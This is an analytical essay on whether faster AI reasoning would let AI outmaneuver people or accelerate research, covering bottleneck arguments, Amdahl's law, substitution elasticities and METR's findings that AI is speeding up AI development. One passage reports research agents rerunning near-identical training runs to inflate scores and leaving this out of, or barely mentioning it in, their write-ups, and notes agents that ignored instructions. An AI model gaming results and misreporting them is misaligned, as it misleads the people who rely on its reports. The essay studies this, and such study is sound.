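Some critics doubt that better thinking would let AI outmaneuver people. Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), expect AI to surpass people at software, hacking and parts of scientific discovery. They also assume, for the sake of argument, that somebody will build an AI with long-term goals. But they doubt that such an AI would beat people who have powerful AI tools of their own.

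Barak and Edelman separate short-term goals from long-term ones. People can judge a bridge design or a computer program as soon as it is finished, but they can't judge a company's ten-year strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out. Predictions also get worse the further ahead they reach, until the most sophisticated method does no better than a simple rule and extra intelligence adds very little. Barak and Edelman therefore expect an AI engineer to be worth much more than an AI chief executive. They doubt that a firm run entirely by AI would have much of an advantage over one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers.

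Most of the facts that will decide whether a ten-year strategy works don't exist yet, so planners have to wait for them rather than find them by thinking or searching.

Barak and Edelman support the claim with the scores of Swedish men on army entrance tests. Chief executives of companies with at least 250 employees scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while doctors scored about 1.2 above, although the executives earned three times as much. They reason that if running a company depended mainly on processing information, companies would hire their leaders from among the very highest scorers.

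That is weak evidence about AI, because companies also choose leaders for their contacts, drive and experience, so the averages don't show what more intelligence would add to a given leader. Among the executives, scores rose with the size of the company, from about 0.4 standard deviations above average in the smallest firms to 0.85 in the largest.

A better reply is that an AI chief executive could revise its plan every hour instead of having to foresee the next ten years. Suppose a competitor cuts its prices on a Friday night. An AI-run firm could change its own prices within minutes. A human chief executive with the same AI advice might read that advice on Saturday and discuss it with colleagues on Monday. Barak and Edelman want the human to understand and approve each decision, which takes time even when the advice is perfect.

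Barak and Edelman note that in chess, teams of people and engines used to beat engines alone, but that no major tournament for such teams seems to have taken place since AlphaZero, presumably because the human no longer adds anything. They think real life is too unpredictable for people to become redundant in the same way. That may hold for ten-year plans, but it is less convincing for the thousands of smaller decisions a company makes during those years.

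An AI firm also only needs to predict better than its rivals, even if its forecasts are still poor. Suppose it competes with one other firm for contracts, and slightly better forecasts let it win 52% of them, with each result independent of the others. Over 1,000 contracts, it has about a 90% chance of winning more than half. Over ten, it has a 43% chance of winning more than half and a 33% chance of winning fewer than half. A small advantage can therefore be decisive in trading or bidding, where contests are frequent. A company makes few ten-year plans, so luck can easily outweigh the same advantage in long-term planning.

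Barak and Edelman also doubt that trial and error can teach an AI long-term strategy. If each step of a plan has a 10% chance of leading to a dead end, only about one attempt in 200 will get through 50 steps, so the AI will rarely see a success it can learn from. It also can't replay a merger the way a chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move. Here too the AI lacks experience, which a company gains only as fast as it does business. Simulations might supply some of that experience if they resemble the market closely enough.

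### Are human forecasters already near the limit?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. They argue that speed gives machines a great advantage in chess but doesn't matter in most other areas. Where it does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, people use narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and control the rest themselves.

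Narayanan and Kapoor think that in many areas the unavoidable error is high and people's error is already close to it. They therefore predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if they work in teams and have simple automated tools.

The prediction has held so far, but only narrowly. On ForecastBench and in Metaculus's summer 2026 tournament, the best AI systems did about as well as the best human forecasters, though both also include questions unrelated to geopolitics.

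AI and people would perform equally well if people were near the error floor and AI had just reached it. They would also perform equally well for a time if the floor were much lower and AI were on its way past people. Results from the next year or two should help distinguish these cases, because in the first case AI's improvement will stall at about the human level.

There is already some evidence that forecasts could be improved by finding more facts. FutureSearch's library experiment showed that GPT-5.6 Sol had missed useful facts, and professional forecasters presumably miss some too. So Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger against an AI that only thinks for longer than against one that also searches more widely.

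The prediction also covers only accuracy, not speed, and a bot can answer in minutes. A government with an AI forecaster no more accurate than a human could get forecasts of the likely effects of 5,000 policies in one morning, which no team of people could produce.

Lawfare's *Myth of the AI Oracle* gives another reason to expect a high floor in politics. Unlike the weather, governments and companies react to what others do. A forecast that a country will invade its neighbor may lead the neighbor's allies to send troops that prevent the invasion. More thinking helps a forecaster anticipate such reactions, but only up to a point, because the people who will react may not have decided what to do.

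### Cars, factories and people's habits

Narayanan and Kapoor's other argument, which doesn't depend on forecasting, is that AI changes the world only when people build products with it and learn to use them, and that both take time however clever the AI is. AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Developers of self-driving cars followed a similar cycle, in which better software allowed more driving and more driving produced better data. It took them more than two decades because they could put cars on the road only as fast as safety allowed.

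Factory owners similarly gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole factories around production lines, nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station. Much of what an organization knows is unwritten, so an AI can't learn it by reading. Finding out whether a drug or an economic policy works requires trying it on people, which societies rightly limit.

All of these arguments are about waiting, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they would apply even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast. Their critics can answer that a company using AI to improve AI doesn't need to persuade customers or redesign anyone else's factories, and could keep its systems in the laboratory until they were far ahead of everyone else's. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take over AI research gradually. They also cite Johan Chu and James Evans, who analyzed more than a billion citations and found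 that it is harder for new ideas to gain recognition in fields that publish more papers. If that applies to AI research, millions of AI systems doing research could produce many papers but few new directions.

Kapoor and people behind the *AI 2027* scenario have since agreed that AI will mostly behave like a normal technology until much stronger systems appear (Kapoor, 2025, *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology*). They still disagree about what would happen after that.

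### Marginal returns to intelligence

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei takes a position between these two camps. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic, so he has a commercial interest in optimism about the technology. He imagines millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thinks it equally implausible that they would transform the world within days and that they would add very little.

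Economists ask how much output rises when a business adds one more worker or machine. An air force that has run out of planes gains little from more pilots. Amodei proposes asking similarly how much being smarter helps with a task, and what else the task needs. He lists five things that can limit how much intelligence helps. The last column of the table below relates them to the uses of time.

| Limiting factor | Amodei's example | What could help |
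|---|---|---|
| Speed of the outside world | Experiments on cells and animals take a certain time | Waiting, or inventing a faster experiment |
| Need for data | Particle physicists have many theories and too few results to choose between them | New experiments, perhaps with a bigger accelerator |
| Intrinsic complexity | Three bodies moving under one another's gravity | Very little, because such systems are chaotic |
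| Constraints from humans | Legal requirements for clinical trials | Persuading people to change the rules |
| Physical laws | Nothing travels faster than light | Nothing |

Thinking about existing facts doesn't directly remove any of these limits, but Amodei expects intelligence to make it possible to work around some of them over time. For instance, a clever biologist might replace an experiment on live mice with a quicker one on cells in a dish.

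In "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei estimates that biology has about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of the field's progress. He guesses that powerful AI could make them at least ten times as often, and so fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10.

He is very skeptical that AI could deliver 100 years of progress in one year, but he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten. These views are consistent if experiments cause delays. Suppose every discovery needs three rounds of experiments and each round takes a year. No project would finish in the first two years, however many ran at once, but thousands could finish in the third.

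The tenfold figure depends on how much of biology's delay comes from a shortage of ideas. Amodei's best example is CRISPR, a part of the bacterial immune system. Scientists had known about it since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that smarter scientists could have realized this much sooner. He also notes that the same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill rather than luck.

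But successful scientists also attract money and talented colleagues, which makes their next discovery easier. Part of those 25 years was also spent gathering facts. Researchers didn't show that CRISPR protects bacteria from viruses until 2007, or that they could aim its cutting enzyme at a chosen piece of DNA until 2012. A faster thinker might have begun those experiments years earlier but would still have had to do them.

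Amodei argues that better thinking could shorten even clinical trials, which seem to need waiting more than anything else. Many trials are large and slow because the drugs barely work, so researchers need many patients to detect any benefit. Halving a drug's effect roughly quadruples the number of patients they need. If better thinking produces much more effective drugs, it reduces the evidence needed to approve them. Regulators approved COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two months would have been enough.

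### What Amodei now thinks about AI building AI

In 2024 Amodei expected AI to help create better AI, but he thought the effect would be smaller than people might imagine because returns to intelligence diminish. He has since become much more concerned about it. In January 2026 he wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that AI was already substantially speeding up Anthropic's work and might be only one or two years from building its successor by itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that can write entire files.

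In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he contrasted this pace with that of legislatures, which can take several years to act. In September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had advanced "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation, and he called for companies to slow down. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he proposed legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors.

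Amodei's forecast for medicine has changed much less. In September he still thought AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. The two views are compatible, since AI researchers do most of their work on computers and don't have to wait for mice to age. He also said in 2024 that the limits he listed mattered most for science outside AI.

Recent evidence supports his concern about AI research. In November 2026, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems twice as quickly as the year before. Ajeya Cotra concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic has passed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, drawing on an investigation by METR, an AI evaluation organization where Cotra works. The threshold requires that progress be twice as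 fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and that AI's own research work, not extra computing power, be a plausible cause. If the acceleration compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

Barak and Edelman suggested that if AI improves mainly through more computing power and data, an AI could gain only so much by rewriting its own software, and self-improvement might depend mostly on acquiring hardware. A doubling that comes largely from AI's own work counts against this argument, because it suggests that better software and ideas could still produce large gains.

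The doubling in overall pace is weaker support for the premise about fixed evidence. Anthropic's AI systems write code and run experiments as well as think, and the overall pace doesn't show which of these sped up the work. A doubling is also far less than the 10 to 100 times by which AI reads and writes faster than people, possibly because people still do the slowest parts of the work or because experiments take as long as before.

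### What a fast reasoner can do besides think

The case for a fast takeoff can rest on fast search as well as fast deliberation, because an AI that reasons fast also searches fast. At two seconds a page, roughly the reading speed Amodei gives, an AI could read an archive of 100,000 pages in a little over two days, and a thousand copies could split it and finish in under four minutes. A person reading at two minutes a page would need more than a year and a half of full-time work. If the deciding fact is in the archive, the AI will probably find it first.

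An AI with more thinking time can choose better experiments and run more of them at once. Suppose a laboratory knows that exactly one of 16 genes causes a disease in mice, and that each test takes a month but can cover several genes together. Testing one gene at a time would take about eight months on average. With more thought, the laboratory could plan to test half of the remaining genes each month, which would take four months. Testing every gene separately at the same time would take only one month, but the laboratory would have to pay for many more mice. To get an answer in less than a month, somebody would have to invent a faster test.

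Sceptics can fairly reply that some facts become available only with time. The fastest AI can act on an inquiry's findings within seconds of publication, but so can any rival with a similar system. That is why Barak and Edelman compare AI with people who have their own AI, and why Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI will be meaningfully more capable than people who use it.

This reply holds only if the rivals' systems are similar. When progress is twice as fast as before, a company six months ahead has a lead that would once have taken a year to build.

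## How much of AI research and other science waits on experiments?

An AI company that is six months ahead of its rivals still has to wait for its experiments to finish, however fast its AI systems think. Suppose that waiting for results takes up a share s of a research project's time, and thinking takes up the rest. If thinking becomes k times faster and nothing else changes, the whole project speeds up by a factor of:

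1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much adding processors would speed up a program. The table applies it to research.

| Share of time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Instant thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 30% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 70% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

If waiting for experiments takes 30% of a project's time, thinking 100 times faster makes the project about 3.3 times faster. Waiting then takes up 98% of the remaining time, so even instant thinking would hardly help further. But if the researchers also halve the waiting by choosing their experiments better, the project becomes about 6.4 times faster. They might skip an experiment whose result wouldn't change their plans or stop a failing one early.

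### How far can thinking replace experiments?

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution. If T is the amount of thinking and E the number of experiments, research output is:

F = [wE^r + (1 − w)T^r]^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight w measures how much experiments matter at the start. If both inputs begin at 1, then 1% more experiments raises output by about w%. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. When thinking becomes 1% cheaper relative to experiments, a laboratory that minimizes its costs will use about σ% more thinking per experiment.

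The next table gives research output when the weights are equal and the number of experiments stays at 1.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times more thinking | Output with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 10 | no ceiling |
| 2 | 30 | no ceiling |

Amdahl's law is the special case in which the elasticity is 0.5 and w is the share of time spent waiting. When the elasticity is below 1, output has a ceiling that depends heavily on the weights. Lowering the weight on experiments from 0.5 to 0.1 raises the ceiling from 2 to 10 at an elasticity of 0.5, and from 16 to 10,000 at an elasticity of 0.8.

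*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) assumes an elasticity of 1 for research in general. It gives thinking a weight of about 0.7, because labor accounts for roughly 70% of American research spending. On those assumptions, 100 times more thinking would multiply research effort by 25. Amdahl's law, with the same 70% for thinking, gives only 3.3. The result therefore depends heavily on the elasticity, which can't be determined from labor's share of spending. That share also overstates the weight of thinking, since laboratories pay technicians for manual work.

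Experiments on AI models are unusual because the result of a training run follows from the program, the data and the random numbers it uses, so in principle someone could work it out without running anything. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, makes this point in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He writes that unlimited AI workers could do a neural network's arithmetic in their heads, though he accepts that this isn't feasible in practice. For any real researcher, a training run produces new evidence, just as a test on mice does.

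### Two estimates from the same spending records

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure the elasticity for AI research to learn whether AI systems could keep speeding up their own improvement with a fixed number of chips.

In their model, algorithms improve at a rate of θ × A^φ × F^λ, where A is the quality of the algorithms, F is research effort and θ is a constant. The exponent φ determines whether past progress makes the next improvement easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Better algorithms also let the same chips run more AI researchers, so the amount of thinking grows with A. Progress becomes explosive if the total exponent on A is above 1.

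Suppose φ and λ are both 0.6. The outcome then depends on the elasticity:

- Above 1, research effort can grow in step with A, so the total exponent is 1.2 and progress explodes.
- At exactly 1, with equal weights, it is 0.9. Research effort has no ceiling, but progress still doesn't explode.
- Below 1, the fixed supply of experiments puts a ceiling on research effort. The exponent falls to 0.6, and percentage growth gradually slows.

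If the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires φ to exceed 1. Ideas would then get easier to find so quickly that even a fixed human staff could set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

One study estimated the elasticity of substitution between thinking and computing, which measures how easily one can replace the other in research. It used data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their research budgets between people and computing, covering 27 company-years between 2014 and 2024. When raw computation was the input, the elasticity was 2.58, high enough for thinking to replace computing easily. When the input was experiments close in size to the largest training runs, the elasticity was −0.10. The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but this estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra thinking is useless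 without more experiments.

The estimates differ because computation became cheaper while training runs became much larger. Suppose the price of computation falls to a tenth of what it was and the largest training run grows a hundredfold. An experiment that uses a fixed fraction of the largest run's computation now costs ten times as much. If a company then spends a larger share of its budget on computing, it could be taking advantage of the lower price or paying more for experiments it can't do without.

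Both estimates have serious weaknesses. Whitfill and Wu had one figure for research computing, a report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. The near-zero estimate therefore assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that it could be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 changed completely when they accounted for the size of training runs, which shouldn't have happened if that version of the model were right.

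### The dispute over the ceiling

With so little direct evidence, both sides have argued from other industries. The research group Epoch AI noted that the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in American manufacturing is about 0.7. If the same figure held for AI research, with equal weights on the two inputs, AI research could reach at most five or six times its present pace, however many AI researchers were added. Epoch said there was no good estimate for AI research itself, but that an elasticity of 0.7 would end a software-driven acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

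Davidson replied that factories are a poor guide. The studies behind such estimates typically cover only about a twofold change in labor per unit of capital, whereas automated AI research could change that ratio by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And more efficient algorithms let a company run more experiments on the same chips.

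A skeptic can answer that the extra experiments would be small, and that only experiments near the size of the largest models count. In his best argument, Davidson replies that over the previous ten years, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell sharply, yet algorithms kept improving. This is good evidence that progress doesn't depend strictly on such experiments, but it doesn't show that progress would have continued without the growth in staff and total computing over the same period.

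His other main argument is weaker. He thinks it's implausible that progress would be capped below ten times today's pace, because abundant thinkers could run smaller experiments, design better ones and improve every part of the software. He bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers. He also cites a survey of eight of them, whose median guess was that progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. These are informed opinions, but the survey asked about replacing average researchers with excellent ones, which nobody has tried.

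Davidson concludes that the elasticity for AI research is probably between about 0.83 and 1. With equal weights, a hundredfold increase in thinking would then multiply the pace by between 6 and 10, so the exact elasticity wouldn't matter much at first. After a 100,000-fold increase, the pace would be between 20 and 316 times today's. He therefore expects a shortage of computing to matter mostly in the later stages. He gives a 10–40% chance that better software alone would deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training computation within a year.

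### What a doubling rules out

The METR investigation that Cotra drew on offers a partial test, because AI has recently added a lot of research labor at one company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team studied Anthropic for 11 weeks between August and October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. The doubling in pace that the team found applies to well-defined tasks. The team was confident that faster growth in training computation didn't explain the doubling, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI.

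If so, AI alone raised the pace by a factor of about 1.8. By Amdahl's law, waiting then took up at most 56% of research time before the speedup, unless AI also shortened the waits. This limit assumes that models improve in proportion to research speed, which is at best roughly true.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out strong claims about bottlenecks. If those claims were true, extra labor should have achieved little, because computing growth hadn't sped up too. He changed his own view only slightly, since he had always thought a later bottleneck more likely. Some useful algorithms may also work only in very large models, so researchers would need larger training runs to discover them. Even if the feedback never becomes explosive, he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times faster.

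His argument depends on the doubling being roughly right. Lorica reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. An increase by a factor of 1.1 would be compatible with almost any bottleneck.

METR also saw no obvious obstacle to further acceleration over the following year, but readers can't check the reasoning. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the published version. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. Even those who saw that evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in more than one way.

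### Rerunning experiments in the hope of a better score

Factors besides a lack of experiments could slow automated research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists possible shortages of computing for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers, as well as of human labor, which stays scarce if AI can do only parts of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) studies only how far AI can replace human thinking and sets aside limits on computing for experiments.

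Tests of AI agents doing research give some idea of whether a lack of experiments or a lack of judgment limits them more now. More results would correct the mistakes of an agent that fails for lack of experiments, while an agent that fails for lack of judgment misuses the results it has or runs the wrong experiments.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, Epoch AI, 2026) tested whether two AI agents could invent a training method as good as one in a recent paper neither had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The agents, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, each had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, a strong existing method to improve on and no internet access.

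GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15% after the researchers allowed for how much its method slowed training. The model seems to have adapted known methods. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both agents used some of their computing power for nearly identical training runs, so that chance would produce a better score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of a model). If a model's score typically varies by one point between identical runs, the best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above average, even if the method does nothing. The agents' reasoning showed they knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own.

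These failures look like poor judgment, because the agents used some of their available experiments in a way that could teach them nothing. A larger experiment budget might still have helped, since a few more varied trials could have revealed something useful.

Owen and Bye also tested two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training. Both still fell short of the original result, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper's text, so not knowing the method can't be the whole problem. Fable 5.1 began to implement the human method but gave up after several bad results. Its attempt is harder to classify because more experiments might have exposed a fault in its program, but it also abandoned an approach it had good reason to believe would work.

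In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) set a broader task. They gave agents six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' authors graded the results and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the researchers' own summary, describes agents that dropped their ambitious targets on the first day, never changed their approach and ignored instructions. The agents therefore lowered their aims before they could have run out of experiments.

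Both studies are small. Owen and Bye used one paper, and Kirgis and colleagues used two. Graders who already have their own answer to a question may also be hard to please.

Agents do much better when they can check their own work. METR measures a model's performance by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take on tasks the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, compared with about an hour in March 2025.

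METR also included tasks that depend on judgment, and models are improving on these too, but from a lower level. METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations they reviewed useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, a task that involves no experiments.

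Judgment and experiments are hard to separate fully, because people and models both learn judgment from results. Developers train models by rewarding successful answers, which Newsroom America notes is harder when success takes a long time to confirm, as it does with the choice of a research direction. A model can practice thousands of programming problems in the time it takes to find out whether one research direction was worthwhile. An agent's poor judgment today may therefore come partly from a shortage of past experiments, even when it has plenty of computing power for its current task.

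Real research contains more of these slow decisions than a benchmark does. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The gap shows that benchmark tasks are easier than everyday research, though it could come from vague instructions and tangled software as much as from slow experiments. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes agents writing code and running experiments while people still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

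### Twelve trillion zeros and a new drug

Mathematicians have almost no experiments to wait for. The Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, concerns the points where a certain function equals zero. In *The Riemann hypothesis is true up to 3·10¹²* (2021), David Platt and Tim Trudgian reported using computers to check about 12 trillion of these zeros and finding every one where the hypothesis predicts. Checking more zeros can't prove the hypothesis, because there are infinitely many of them.

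Proving the hypothesis for all of them takes reasoning rather than measurement. A computer can check every step of a proof written in a language such as Lean. Because finding and checking a proof involve almost no waiting, faster thinking can speed up such work nearly in proportion.

Drug developers are near the other extreme. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but it has to test the drug on patients to learn whether it works. Nobody can work out from the drug's structure how it will affect hundreds of patients, and a trial can't show that a drug slows a disease until untreated patients have had time to get worse.

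Suppose a drug takes four years to design and eight years to test. Designing it in an afternoon would cut the total from 12 years to eight, making the project only 1.5 times faster. Amodei suggests that more effective drugs would need smaller trials, which could shorten the eight years, but patients would still have to take the drug and wait for its effects.

AI could also increase the number of successful drugs without making any single trial faster. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes validating AI-generated ideas as the new bottleneck in science. Suppose a laboratory can test 20 ideas a year and one in 50 works. It will average one success every two and a half years, whether it has a list of 100 ideas or 100,000. If better reasoning about which ideas to test raises the success rate to one in ten, the same 20 tests will produce an average of two successes a year.

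### Can better reasoning get by with fewer tests?

Medical diagnosis can show how much it helps to choose evidence well, because doctors have to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft turned difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulations and gave them to physicians and to an AI system called MAI-DxO. Both started with the same short description of each case and had to request any further information.

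The researchers tracked spending as well as accuracy, because accuracy alone can't show whether the AI needed fewer tests. In MAI-DxO, one language model plays a panel of doctors. One doctor keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another chooses tests, a third argues against the leading diagnosis, and a fourth objects to expensive tests that would add little information.

Using OpenAI's o3 model, this panel diagnosed 80% of the cases correctly and spent 20% less on consultations and tests than physicians, who were right 20% of the time. It also spent 70% less than o3 alone, with about the same accuracy, because it deliberated better about what to ask for. The comparison with o3 is more useful for judging the value of reasoning, because both used the same model, while the physicians had to work without reference books.

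Suppose a research project could cut its waiting by the same proportions. In the earlier example, with 30% waiting and thinking 100 times faster, the project would run at about 4 times its original speed with a 20% cut and about 10 times with a 70% cut, compared with 3.3 times without any cut. Spending on tests is only a rough stand-in for waiting time, though. A doctor who skips nine unnecessary scans saves a lot of money, but if the tenth test is a bacterial culture that takes three days to grow, the patient may still wait three days for the diagnosis.

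The simulated cases also had known answers, and results arrived immediately on request. Real patients sometimes have a disease that no available test can yet detect, so their doctors can only ask them to come back in a month.
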